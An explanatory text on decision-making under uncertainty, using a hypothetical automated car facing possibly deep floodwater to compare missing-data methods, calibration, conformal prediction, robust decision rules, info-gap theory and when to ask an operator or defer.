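Dropping incomplete cases while building a model is simple, but it wastes data and can leave an unrepresentative sample. It would have removed 254 of the 678 Bordeaux patients. Once in use, a model that needs complete data gives no estimate when an input is missing. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* reports that two versions of PREDICT, a breast cancer calculator, could not produce estimates for about a quarter of the patients in one dataset. In a moving car, having no estimate is dangerous unless the designer has specified what the car should do next.

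Filling in one value, such as an average or a default, treats a guess as a measurement. In the example, it turns a 5% risk into 0.27%. The method can still work if the prediction program is flexible enough to learn that the filled-in value marks a gap, and its training data included enough gaps. It is also quick. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults* proposes filling in the median for a hospital blood-clot model, partly because more complex methods would need extra models running in real time.

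Multiple imputation fills the gap several times with values drawn from their estimated distribution, makes a prediction from each, and averages the results. In the example, 6.65% of the draws are alarms, which imply a 71% chance of deep water, and the rest imply 0.27%. The average is the 5% prior, which would be correct if the gap carried no information, but here it does, so 5% is much too low. If the car could stop only in a fast lane, where the threshold for stopping is 10%, it would drive into the water because the 5% estimate falls below that threshold.

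A program can account for a missing message by including how likely one is in each state. If the prior probability of deep water is 5%, and messages go missing 30% of the time in deep water and 1% of the time in shallow water, Bayes' rule gives the probability of deep water after a missing message as 0.05 × 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 61%. This estimate is reliable only if the assumptions about why messages go missing are correct. If the manufacturer waterproofs the sensor, a missing message may become equally likely in deep and shallow water, but the program will still return 61% until someone updates it. Catoire and colleagues call this kind of change "missingness shift".

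They also compared methods on the Bordeaux patients using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Fitting a separate model to each pattern of missing inputs scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with added markers for the gaps 0.299. These results give only limited support for modelling the gaps, because the best method barely beat a constant forecast of 21.7%, the share of patients with severe injuries, which would have scored 0.170. The other two did worse than that forecast. Separate models also have too little data for rare patterns. Ten inputs can be present or missing in 1,024 combinations, and one pattern in Bordeaux had only two patients.

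### Old readings

A system that keeps using its last reading should become less certain as the reading ages. A Kalman filter, the most common kind of tracking filter, does this by adding variance at every time step and removing some when a measurement arrives. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) gives equations in which a lost measurement removes no variance, so the uncertainty keeps growing.

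The depth gauge in the previous section takes ten readings a second. Just after a reading, the variance of its filter's estimate is about 23 square centimetres, and each tenth of a second after that adds about 13. Suppose the last estimate was 20 centimetres, the car treats any depth over 50 centimetres as deep, and the errors are normally distributed.

| Time since last reading | Standard deviation | Probability of deep water |
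|---|---:|---:|
| 0 s | 4.8 cm | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 s | 9.4 cm | 0.07% |
| 1.0 s | 12.4 cm | 0.8% |
| 1.5 s | 14.7 cm | 2.1% |
| 3.0 s | 20.3 cm | 7.0% |

The car should stop after 1.5 seconds, even though its best estimate of the water's depth is still 20 centimetres and nothing has indicated deeper water. A program that stored the estimate without recording when the depth was measured would keep driving.

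Uncertainty grows much faster when the system being tracked is unstable, such as a drone that is tipping over. If each step multiplies the error by *a*, it multiplies the variance by *a*². When each reading has probability *p* of being lost, independently of the others, the average variance stays bounded only if *pa*² is less than 1. If errors grow by 25% a step, this means fewer than 64% of readings can be lost. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) studies this critical loss rate for more complex systems. Even when the average variance is bounded, a long run of losses can cause a crash before the readings return.

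Keeping the last value can work well when conditions change slowly. Digitale and colleagues tested it on records from 886 children on ventilators in intensive care while developing a tool to predict when a child can breathe without a breathing tube. They divided the records into four-hour windows, filled the existing gaps, and then made 300 versions of the complete dataset with values deleted. The deletions covered all three of Rubin's mechanisms and left about 10%, 18% or 36% of the values missing.

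Of the methods compared, carrying the last value forward reproduced the deleted numbers most accurately and generally gave the best predictions. The amount of missing data mattered more than the reason it was missing. Multiple imputation was too slow for real-time use because the available software had to refit its models for each new patient.

The test somewhat favoured using the last value, since the researchers had filled many of the original gaps from neighbouring readings. The method was still among the best when they checked only values that had actually been recorded. It was most accurate for measurements that stayed stable, but its average accuracy over thousands of stable windows shows little about how it would work for a child whose condition collapses just after a reading, when the old value may be the most misleading one available.

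### Losing sensors in a driving system

Driving systems often combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested how well BEVFusion, a program that combines the two, detects objects when either input is poor. Without retraining the program, they ran it on recorded drives from Boston and Singapore after blurring parts of the camera images with patterns taken from dirty lenses and deleting lidar points at random. Their main measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the program finds more objects with fewer false detections.

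| Lidar points deleted | Lidar alone | Lidar with a clear camera |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

Blurring the camera images while leaving the lidar intact reduced the combined score only from 68.5 to 65.7. The program therefore depends mainly on its lidar, which a designer who saw only the score on undamaged data would not know. Removing the first 60% of the lidar points lowered the combined score by less than 5, but removing the next 30% lowered it by almost 14.

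The random deletions make the lidar test easier than real fog. The deleted returns are missing completely at random, whereas fog tends to remove returns first from distant objects, which a fast car most needs to detect early. Fog can also produce false returns, which deletion does not imitate.

When a sensor fails, a program trained only on complete data may lose more than that sensor's information, because it has learned to rely on combinations of inputs. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) reports results consistent with this in programs that combine images and text. Developers can counter this extra loss by switching off sensors at random during training. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), doing so raised an event detector's score from 0.741 to 0.982 when four of its eight sensors were lost, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With seven sensors lost,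 the detector trained this way scored only 0.586, since training cannot replace information that no sensor supplies.

A system should report more uncertainty when its data are incomplete. The asthma model in *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting* (2026) still makes predictions when data streams are missing, but with greater uncertainty, and it does not fill in an unrealistically complete record.

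### Calibration

A system is *calibrated* if events it assigns a 2% probability happen about 2% of the time. The car's 2% threshold is meaningful only if its probabilities are calibrated, and not just on average.

Suppose fog impairs the water sensor on 10% of 100,000 approaches to water, and the program ignores the weather.

| | Clear air | Fog | All approaches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Silent alarms | 84,015 | 9,560 | 93,575 |
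| Of these, deep water | 225 | 250 | 475 |
| Share that are deep | 0.27% | 2.6% | 0.51% |

A program that estimated a 0.51% chance of deep water whenever the sensor was silent would be perfectly calibrated overall. But it would proceed every time, and more than half of its drives into deep water would happen in fog. Testers should check calibration separately for each condition that changes the sensor's reliability, including each common pattern of missing inputs.

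### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* turns a program's estimates into ranges that are guaranteed to contain the true value at a chosen rate. The developer sets aside cases with known answers, called the calibration set, and measures the program's error on each. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 90th smallest error, then subtracts it from each new estimate to get the bottom of the range and adds it to get the top. If that error is 13 centimetres, an estimate of 20 centimetres becomes a range of 7 to 33 centimetres.

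The range contains the true value at least 90% of the time, no matter how poor the program is, but a poor program gets wider ranges. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are drawn at random from the same conditions.

The 90% is an average over all cases. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, prove that it still holds after a program fills in missing inputs, whatever the reason for the gaps. In their simulations, however, the ranges contained the true value much less than 90% of the time when the most informative input was missing, and higher success in more complete cases kept the average up. They correct this by hiding the same inputs in the calibration set, so that the errors reflect what the program can do without them.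 They prove that this works for every pattern of gaps if values are missing completely at random, a condition that the gauge swept away by the flood does not meet. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) proves a guarantee for general missing-data mechanisms, but only on average over all the cases in which a given input is missing, not for each combination of gaps.

A 90% range is also too weak for the car, because the true depth can fall outside it one time in ten, five times the 2% threshold. A 98% guarantee needs at least 49 calibration cases. If deep water carries a loss of 10,000, the threshold is 0.2%, and the matching 99.8% guarantee needs at least 499 cases.

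The guarantee no longer applies when test conditions differ from calibration conditions. Suppose the gauge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres in clear air, so the 90% range extends 13.2 centimetres either way. If fog doubles the standard deviation, the same range contains the true depth only 59% of the time, and the output does not show the change.

A change in conditions can also make the ranges wider than necessary. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the new cases were easier than the calibration cases, and the success rate rose from 90% to 94.6%. Calibrating on the easier cases brought the rate back to 90% and made the ranges about 15% narrower. For a car, overly wide ranges mean more needless stops.

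If developers have calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, they can give those cases more weight. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) addresses the harder problem of new conditions for which nobody has recorded the right answers. The method uses the program's own guesses in place of those answers. In image-recognition tests it recovered some of the lost reliability, but it gave longer lists of possible answers. It also assumes a limit on how far conditions have changed, which a car entering unfamiliar fog may be unable to check.

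## Choosing an action when the probabilities are uncertain

If the alarm stays silent, the probability of deep water is 0.27% in clear air and 2.6% if fog has impaired the sensor. The car can combine the two figures if its designers can justify a probability of fog. Suppose they cannot, because the degradation detector is new and nobody has checked it against real fog. The evidence then supports only a range from 0.27% to 2.6%, which includes the 2% threshold for stopping. Statisticians call such a range an *imprecise probability*.

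Stopping still has a loss of 20. The expected loss of proceeding now ranges from 2.7 to 26.2, so proceeding is better at the low end of the range and stopping at the high end. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. The table applies them to the car, using the same invented losses.

| Rule | Proceed | Stop | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Expected loss at a best estimate of 1.4% | 14.4 | 20 | Proceed |
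| Worst outcome | 1000 | 20 | Stop |
| Worst expected loss over the range | 26.2 | 20 | Stop |
| Worst regret over the range | 6.2 | 17.3 | Proceed |
| Worst regret over the two states | 980 | 20 | Stop |
| E-admissibility | Best below 2% | Best above 2% | Keep both |

### A single best estimate

The simplest rule is to pick one probability and minimise the expected loss. At the midpoint of the range, the probability of deep water is about 1.4% and the expected loss from proceeding is 14.4, so the car should proceed. But if the designers think fog is 80% likely, the probability of deep water is about 2.2% and the car should stop.

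There is a good argument for choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. If a car makes the same choice on thousands of drives and its probability estimates are calibrated, no other rule that uses the same information gives a lower average loss. The statistician Abraham Wald also showed that, under broad conditions, any decision rule worth considering is the best rule for some set of prior probabilities, or a limit of such rules. A rule is worth considering if no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in one. On this view, a designer who refuses to state probabilities still uses them implicitly.

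The probability estimates may not be calibrated. An estimate of 1.4% leads to the same action whether it comes from 10,000 recorded approaches in fog or from averaging two guesses. The rule is therefore better suited to hazards that occur often enough for engineers to check the estimate, such as slippery roads in winter, than to much rarer ones, such as blinded sensors over deep water.

### The smallest worst outcome

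Wald also studied a rule that needs no probabilities. The designer finds the largest loss each action could cause and chooses the action whose largest loss is smallest. Proceeding could cause a loss of 1000 and stopping causes a loss of 20, so the car stops. Economists call this rule minimax when it is applied to losses and maximin when it is applied to gains.

The rule takes no account of how likely each listed state is. The car would stop even if the chance of deep water were one in a billion, so it would stop at every dip in the road. But if a stopped car might be struck by a lorry, with a loss of 1,200, the rule would select driving on, even if the collision were far less likely than deep water.

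Choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome works best when the designer is sure that one action's worst outcome is mild, and nobody can usefully estimate the probabilities. A faulty infusion pump that can safely stop may meet both conditions.

### The smallest worst expected loss

A less extreme rule keeps the probabilities but assumes the worst value in the range. For proceeding, the worst value is 2.6%, which gives an expected loss of 26.2. The loss from stopping is 20 at any probability, so the car stops.

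Under this rule, unlike the previous one, new evidence can change the decision. If tests showed that fog reduces the sensor's detection rate only to 70%, the top of the range would fall to about 1.6% and the car would proceed. The decision also depends on the loss from stopping. In the fast lane, where that loss is 100, the car would drive on.

Only the top of the range affects the answer in this example, so the designer has to be able to defend that figure. An engineer who is unsure may widen the range, and the car will then stop more often without any new information about the road. If the losses already include a margin for caution, the designer has counted it twice. The rule suits a severe, irreversible hazard when a safe stop does little harm and the range comes from tests.

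### The smallest worst regret

*Regret* is the difference between the loss from an action and the smallest loss that any listed action would have given in the same circumstances. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. Which action this is depends on whether "circumstances" means the possible probabilities or the possible states.

Over the range of probabilities, proceeding has a maximum regret of 6.2. This occurs at 2.6%, where the expected loss is 26.2 from proceeding and 20 from stopping. Stopping has a maximum regret of 17.3, which occurs at 0.27%, where the expected loss from proceeding is only 2.7. The car should proceed because that choice has the smaller maximum regret.

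The worst regret is 980 for proceeding, if the water is deep, and 20 for stopping, if the stop is needless. These are the same differences that set the 2% threshold. The car should stop because stopping has the smaller worst regret.

The version based on states ignores sensor evidence, so the car would stop at every dip, as under the worst-outcome rule. The version based on the range is more practical. With only two actions, it gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range as the best estimate. The car proceeds when 1000 × (top) − 20 is less than 20 − 1000 × (bottom), that is, when the average of the top and bottom is below 2%. The worst-expected-loss rule is equivalent to using the top of the range as the estimate.

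Regret also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the car could also reverse to the last junction at a loss of 5. Reversing becomes the best choice, and adding it swaps the order of the other two. The worst regret of proceeding rises to 21.2, because at 2.6% the car could have reversed instead, while the worst regret of stopping stays at 17.3. If a van then blocks the way back, a program that moves to its second choice will stop, while one that recalculates regret without the option to reverse will proceed.

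Comparing actions by their regret over the range of probabilities suits cases where both mistakes have serious consequences, such as deciding whether to stop in moving traffic. It is less suitable when one mistake can kill and the other only causes delay, unless the losses already give death enough weight.

### E-admissibility

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping any action that has the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the range. He called such actions *E-admissible*. Proceeding is best below 2% and stopping is best above it, so the car keeps both.

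The rule treats the range as all that anyone knows and adds no attitude to risk. Designers can use it to find out whether the uncertainty affects the choice. If the whole range were below 2%, only proceeding would remain, and every rule in the table that uses the range would agree. Designers would then not need to narrow the range. When two actions remain, the car needs another rule to choose between them. Levi suggested comparing their worst outcomes, which here leads to stopping. The car could also seek more information or hand over the decision, which the next section covers.

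E-admissibility can exclude a sensible compromise. Suppose the car could crawl through the dip, with a loss of 6 if the water is shallow and 720 if it is deep. Crawling has an expected loss of 7.9 at the bottom of the probability range and 24.7 at the top. E-admissibility excludes it because either proceeding or stopping has a lower expected loss at every probability. Yet crawling has a worst regret of 5.2, compared with 6.2 for proceeding and 17.3 for stopping. People who value a hedge will see this as a reason to reject E-admissibility, while others will reply that crawling is the wrong choice whatever the true probability is.

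### Which rule suits the flooded road

For the car in the fog, the strongest case is for choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss, provided that the car can stop somewhere safe, because a needless stop does little harm and is reversible, unlike driving into deep water. If the car can stop only in a fast lane, both actions are dangerous and the regret rule becomes more attractive. With a loss of 100 for stopping, however, the whole range of probabilities lies below the 10% threshold, so the car should proceed under either rule.

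Before relying on any rule, designers should check the assumptions behind the probability range. The range of 0.27% to 2.6% assumes a prior probability of exactly 5%. If the prior could lie anywhere from 2% to 10%, the range widens to between 0.10% and 5.4%. The worst regret of proceeding rises to 33.6 and that of stopping to 19.0, so the regret rule now favours stopping as well. Its earlier recommendation to proceed depended on a precise prior, which the designers may have had no more reason to trust than the fog estimate.

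The designers should also choose the rule before they see which action it leads to. With six rows in the table and two possible actions, someone who chooses the rule afterwards can justify either action.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a requirement instead of a range. The designer states the largest acceptable loss and makes a best estimate, then calculates how wrong the estimate can be before each action fails the requirement. The preferred action is the one that tolerates the largest error. In symbols, the robustness of an action *a* is the largest *h* for which:

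Expected loss of *a* ≤ *L*, for every *p* within *h* of the estimate

Here *L* is the largest acceptable loss, and *h* is what Ben-Haim calls the horizon of uncertainty. Suppose the designers use the clear-air figure of 0.27% as their estimate.

| Requirement | Error that proceeding tolerates | Error that stopping tolerates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most 20 | 1.73 percentage points | Any error | Stop |
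| Expected loss of at most 10 | 0.73 percentage points | None, because it already fails | Proceed |

Proceeding meets the limit of 20 as long as the probability of deep water is no more than 2%, which is 1.73 percentage points above the estimate. Stopping always costs 20, so it meets the limit at any probability. If the limit is 10, stopping fails to meet it, but proceeding meets it as long as the probability is no more than 1%.

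The stricter requirement therefore favours the action that might drown the passengers. This is consistent with the theory, which compares actions by how reliably they can achieve a stated goal. In a hazardous setting, an ambitious target for average performance can thus lead to more dangerous behaviour. A small change in the limit can also reverse the decision. If the limit were 19.9 instead of 20, stopping would not meet it and the car would proceed. Designers should base the limit on what people can tolerate and check how small changes to it affect the decision.

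The starting estimate also matters. If the designers began at the midpoint, 1.4%, proceeding would have an expected loss of 14.4, and neither action could meet a limit of 10.

### The dispute over info-gap

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has criticised the theory since 2006. In *The rise and rise of voodoo decision making*, Sniedovich (2022) objects that the theory's analysis is local. It starts at an estimate, moves outwards and stops at the first value at which the action fails, without examining the values beyond. Yet the theory is meant for cases in which the estimate may be little better than a guess. If the estimate is poor, he argues, there is no reason to think the truth lies near it.

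The online review *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) contains a simple example. An unknown number *u* could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the best guess is 3, and the requirement is that 3 + 5*u* be at most 20. The requirement holds up to *u* = 3.4, so the guess can be too low by at most 0.4. That figure doesn't show how likely the requirement is to hold, because the model assigns no likelihood to any value of *u*.

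Sniedovich also argues that the theory is an old idea under a new name. Engineers had used the "radius of stability", the distance from a system's normal setting to the nearest failure, since about 1960. He describes info-gap's robustness model as a simple case of Wald's maximin, the worst-case rule. The formula above supports this description, since checking every *p* within *h* of the estimate is the same as checking the worst one.

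Sniedovich quotes other researchers who share some of these concerns. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their 2018 comparison of robustness measures because they considered local measures unsuitable for deep uncertainty. They also noted that info-gap assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. In a 2013 review, Hayes and colleagues advised ecologists not to use info-gap as a default, partly because its results are sensitive to the first estimate. Sniedovich also quotes Knoke, who found his criticism often too harsh in tone but worth taking seriously.

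Ben-Haim does not regard the info-gap method as worst-case analysis because, as he and Jeske wrote in 2003, "there is no worst case" when the horizon of uncertainty is unknown and unbounded. He also accepts that the amount of error a plan can tolerate is not a likelihood. In 1994 he wrote that the available information does not allow anyone to judge how likely failure is, and that trying to do so could be dangerous. In his view, the method is a way to work out how much error a plan can survive when people have no sound basis for saying more. In *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math*, Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015) suggest that the ideas behind info-gap can still guide people's reasoning about problems too uncertain for realistic mathematical models.

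The reply about worst cases does not apply to the car, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the worst expected loss from proceeding is 1000. Sniedovich's objection about local analysis is also weaker here than in most problems, because the expected loss of proceeding rises steadily with the probability of deep water. Once proceeding fails the requirement, it fails at every higher probability. With several interacting uncertain quantities, an action could fail in a small region near the estimate and work everywhere else, yet info-gap would give it a poor score.

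Info-gap is most useful for the car as a test of sensitivity. The limit of 20 allows an error of 1.73 percentage points, but fog raises the probability of deep water by about 2.3 points, so proceeding is not robust to a hazard the designers already know about. Someone still has to compare the tolerated error with evidence about how large the errors are, which requires much of the judgement about likelihood that the theory is meant to avoid.

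### Sequences of decisions

Each decision on a journey affects which options the car has later. When the system can observe the state, engineers model the journey as a Markov decision process and solve it with the Bellman equation, working backwards from the end. The value of a position is the smallest expected loss from there onwards, which is the loss from the next step plus the value of the position that step leads to.

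A *robust Markov decision process* replaces each transition probability with a set of possible probabilities and plans for the worst member of the set:

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ max over *P* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of Σ *P*(*s*′) × (loss(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *V*(*s*′)) ]

Here *s* is the present state, *a* an action, *s*′ a possible next state, and 𝒫(*s*, *a*) the set of probability distributions that the designer considers possible after that action. The inner step finds the worst distribution for each action, and the outer step chooses the action whose expected loss under that distribution is smallest. This applies the rule of the smallest worst expected loss to every decision.

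The equation assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the worst distribution for one state and action does not restrict the worst distribution for any other. The name comes from the case of two probabilities that vary independently, where the possible pairs fill a rectangle. Without some form of this assumption, the backward calculation generally fails, and computing the best plan can take impractically long.

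Rectangularity can make the plan too cautious. Suppose a road crosses two dips in neighbouring valleys, with nowhere to stop between them. A storm has passed over one of the valleys, but nobody knows which. The probability of deep water is 2.6% in the valley the storm crossed and 0.3% in the other. Driving into deep water ends the journey and carries a penalty of 1000, while turning back before the first dip carries a penalty of 40.

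The worst-case calculation begins at the second dip, where the worst probability is 2.6% and the expected loss is 26. The worst probability at the first dip is also 2.6%, so the expected loss of the whole crossing is 0.026 × 1000 + 0.974 × 26 = 51.3. The loss from turning back is 40, so the car turns back.

The rectangular calculation assumed a storm in both valleys, but there was only one storm. Whichever valley it hit, the expected loss of the crossing is about 28.9, so the car should proceed. The error grows with the number of decisions. With ten dips in ten valleys and one storm, the expected loss is about 52, but the rectangular calculation gives 232.

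A designer can reduce this excess in two main ways. The first is to add the storm's location to the state, so that the model ties the two probabilities together. But the car cannot observe the location, so the problem becomes partially observable and harder to solve. The second is to limit how many steps can take their worst values. In the example, a limit of one gives the correct figure of 28.9, but only because the designer knew there was one storm.

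If the sets contain the true probabilities, the rectangular calculation may overestimate a plan's expected loss but never underestimates it. An overestimate can still lead to a worse choice. For example, a car that turns back too readily may end up on a more dangerous road.

The car cannot observe the depth of the water either, so it needs a robust version of the partially observable model. In *Operational Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Keith (2019) developed one for collecting information when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. The reward in this model can depend on the system's belief, so a plan can gain from reducing uncertainty as well as from acting under it. The model outperformed existing methods on standard test problems in computer experiments, and Keith also applied it to detecting cyberattacks. The standard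 problems, such as deciding when to feed a crying baby, are far smaller than anything a car would face on a road, so the results are little evidence of whether the method would run fast enough in traffic.

### Conditional value at risk

Rules based on expected loss treat a 1% chance of losing 1000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) gives more weight to bad outcomes by averaging the loss over only a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. CVaR equals the expected loss when that share is 100%, and approaches the largest possible loss as the share shrinks towards zero.

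At a 0.27% probability of deep water, the worst 5% of drives include all those that end in deep water. If the car proceeds, the average loss over that 5% is 2.7 / 0.05, or about 54. The loss from stopping is always 20, so the car should stop, even though the expected loss from proceeding is only 2.7. Using the worst 5% of drives instead of all drives lowers the probability of deep water at which the car should stop from 2% to 0.1%.

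CVaR addresses a different problem from imprecise probability because it starts with one set of probabilities, but the two are connected. The average loss over the worst 5% equals the worst expected loss when each outcome could be up to 20 times as likely as estimated. A designer who uses CVaR at that level therefore allows for deep water being up to 20 times as likely as the model predicts. The designer should check that the loss of 1000 does not already include an allowance for the severity of the outcome, or the car will stop more often than intended.

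### Robust Decision Making

The rules above give an answer for a stated range. Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, is a method for finding out when a plan would fail, so that people can improve it before using it. It is meant for *deep uncertainty*, which Lempert and colleagues defined in 2003 as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

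Analysts begin with a proposed plan and a list of uncertain assumptions. They test the plan by computer under many combinations of those assumptions, often thousands, and record where it fails to meet its goals. Then they look for a short description of the conditions the failures share. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again, and the people responsible weigh the cost of the change.

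The car's simplest plan is to proceed whenever the water alarm is silent. The plan fails when the expected loss of proceeding is greater than 20. That loss depends on the prior probability of deep water and the share of deep water that the sensor misses, both of which are uncertain. If the false alarm rate stays at 2%, Bayes' rule can be used to find the values of these two quantities at which the plan starts to fail.

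| Prior probability of deep water | The plan fails if the sensor misses more than |
|---:|---:|
| 2% | 98% of deep water |
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% |

On a road where deep water is present 2% of the time, the plan is acceptable with almost any sensor. At 20%, it fails if the sensor's miss rate is even slightly above the 5% it achieves in clear air. The designers could program the car to disregard the alarm's silence at known flooding spots, or to do so only when there are signs of fog. They don't need to agree on how common fog is to decide this.

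Robust Decision Making covers the whole range of assumptions that the analysts specify, so it avoids Sniedovich's objection to local analysis. It cannot reveal a failure that depends on something they left out, such as a road surface that has washed away under shallow water. Someone must still judge whether the conditions in which a plan fails are likely enough to matter, but only after learning which probabilities affect the decision, which is easier than settling all of them at the start.

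It is also slow, because analysts have to build the model and interpret the results. It therefore suits work done in advance, such as designing a car's rules or an emergency plan. The car can then apply the finished rules in a fraction of a second.

### Planning for a nuclear emergency

After a nuclear accident, officials may have to order an evacuation before they know how much radioactive material will escape or where the wind will carry it. From January 2017 to December 2019, CONFIDENCE, a European research project with 31 partners from 18 countries, studied how to make such decisions. According to the project's own summary, *CONFIDENCE* (2020), nobody had seriously investigated uncertainty in the decision process for nuclear emergencies before.

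According to the researchers, the main sources of uncertainty in predicting the spread of radioactive material are wind direction, atmospheric stability, and the release's start time, size and composition. They used ensembles, which are sets of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Up to seven groups of modellers ran these simulations for hypothetical accidents in Norway and the Netherlands, and fed the results into models of radiation doses and contaminated food. One exercise also compared the predictions with data from the 2011 Fukushima accident.

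Choosing a response also involves disagreement about values. One strategy may lower radiation doses more, while another costs less or lets people return home sooner. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) gives each strategy a score on every criterion, multiplies the scores by weights for the importance of each criterion, and adds up the results. The standard form needs a single number for each score and weight. *MCDA handling uncertainties* (2020) describes an existing tool adapted to accept probability distributions instead. The program draws random values for the scores and weights, runs the standard analysis on each set, and combines the results into one ranking that shows the uncertainty.

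Suppose evacuation ranks first in 700 of 1,000 such runs and sheltering indoors ranks first in the other 300. Officials could conclude from these totals that evacuation is usually the better choice. An analyst using Robust Decision Making would then examine the 300 runs and might find that sheltering ranks first whenever the release begins within two hours, before people can leave. Officials could act on that finding because they may learn the timing before they have to decide. The figure of 700 also depends on the input distributions and could change if those were wrong.

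CONFIDENCE has the same general aim as Robust Decision Making, but its decision tool ranks strategies rather than searching for the conditions in which they fail. The project also developed indicators of robustness to help officials decide which results to use. It tested ways of showing officials probability maps, which they appreciated.

The evidence that these tools improve decisions is limited. The CONFIDENCE researchers presented the decision tool at workshops, where participants applied it to fictional scenarios, and used the feedback to improve it. *Facilitating the Decision-Making Process After a Nuclear Accident* (2021) describes similar exercises in the Netherlands and Slovakia, in which panels discussed how a small city should recover from an invented accident. The tool helped people with different backgrounds express their views and agree on a strategy. Agreement is valuable in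 an emergency, but it is not evidence that the chosen strategy would have worked best. The organisers had also identified eight possible strategies before the panels met, and the panels could not have found out whether a better one was missing by repeatedly ranking those eight.

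## Deciding whether to act, ask for information or hand over

A car that is unsure whether to proceed or stop can sometimes get help before it chooses. To *ask* is to seek a specific piece of information, such as a remote operator's view of the water, while still making the decision. To *defer* is to hand the decision to a person or another system. To *abstain* is to decline to give a decision, whether by asking, deferring or stopping. Asking and deferring both take time and depend on someone being free to respond. The figures in the examples are again invented for illustration unless a source is named.

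### The value of information

When the alarm stays silent in fog, the probability of deep water is 2.6%, so the car should stop, at a loss of 20. If an operator could tell it for certain how deep the water is, the car would stop and lose 20 in deep water, and proceed and lose nothing in shallow water.

Expected loss with a perfect answer = 0.026 × 20 + 0.974 × 0 = 0.52

The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer lowers the expected loss, here 20 − 0.52, or about 19.5. If each minute of waiting adds a loss of 1, asking is worthwhile only when the answer comes within about 19.5 minutes. In a busy lane, where waiting might add 10 a minute, the limit would be just under two minutes.

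| Probability of deep water | Best action without an answer | Expected loss without an answer | Expected loss with a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.27% | Proceed | 2.7 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| 2% | Either | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 2.6% | Stop | 20 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| 50% | Stop | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | Stop | 20 | 18 | 2 |

An answer is worth most at the 2% threshold, where the choice of action is least certain. At 50%, there is more uncertainty about the water, but the answer is worth only half as much because stopping is already clearly better.

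Asking can also spare the designers from choosing between the regret rule and the worst-expected-loss rule when probabilities are imprecise. If they know only that the probability lies between 0.27% and 2.6%, a perfect answer is worth at least 2.6 throughout that range. Asking is therefore better than either action, whatever the true probability in that range, when the answer will come within two and a half minutes.

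An operator can be wrong, so the system should model the error rates of the operator's replies as it would a sensor's. Suppose an operator looking at the car's camera image reports deep water 2% of the time when the water is shallow. If the operator also misses 10% of deep water, the answer is worth about 16.5. If the operator misses half, it is worth about 6.3. If the operator misses 80%, it is worth nothing, because the probability of deep water would still be 2.1% after a report of shallow water, and the car should stop whatever the operator replies. Fog that blinds the water sensor may also blur the camera image, so the operator may be least accurate when the car most needs help.

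When deciding whether to give up waiting, the car should ignore the minutes already spent, because it cannot recover them. A car that has waited 15 minutes and expects an answer in another 5 should keep waiting, even though the total will exceed 19.5 minutes. But a long silence is evidence that no answer is coming. Suppose the connection is dead for 5% of requests, and a working one brings a reply within a minute 95% of the time. After a minute without a reply, the probability that the connection is dead rises from 5% to 51%.

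### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when such a machine should decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer has no loss, any wrong answer has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss of *d*. The expected loss of giving the most probable answer is 1 minus its probability. Chow's rule is therefore to abstain when:

1 − (highest probability) > *d*

If declining is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

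The car's two mistakes have very different losses, so it needs a more general version of the rule, which is to abstain when abstaining has a lower expected loss than every action on its list. If the car waits *w* minutes for an answer from an operator who is always right, its expected loss is *w* + 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of deep water. Asking is better than proceeding when *p* is above *w*/980, and better than stopping when *p* is below 1 − *w*/20.

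| Expected wait | Proceed if the probability of deep water is below | Stop if it is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 0.1% | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 0.5% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 1.5% | 25% |
| 19 minutes | 1.9% | 5% |

Between the two figures, the car should ask. This range narrows as the wait grows and disappears at 19.6 minutes. If a designer sets fixed limits based on a one-minute wait, the car will ask far too often once the wait reaches fifteen minutes.

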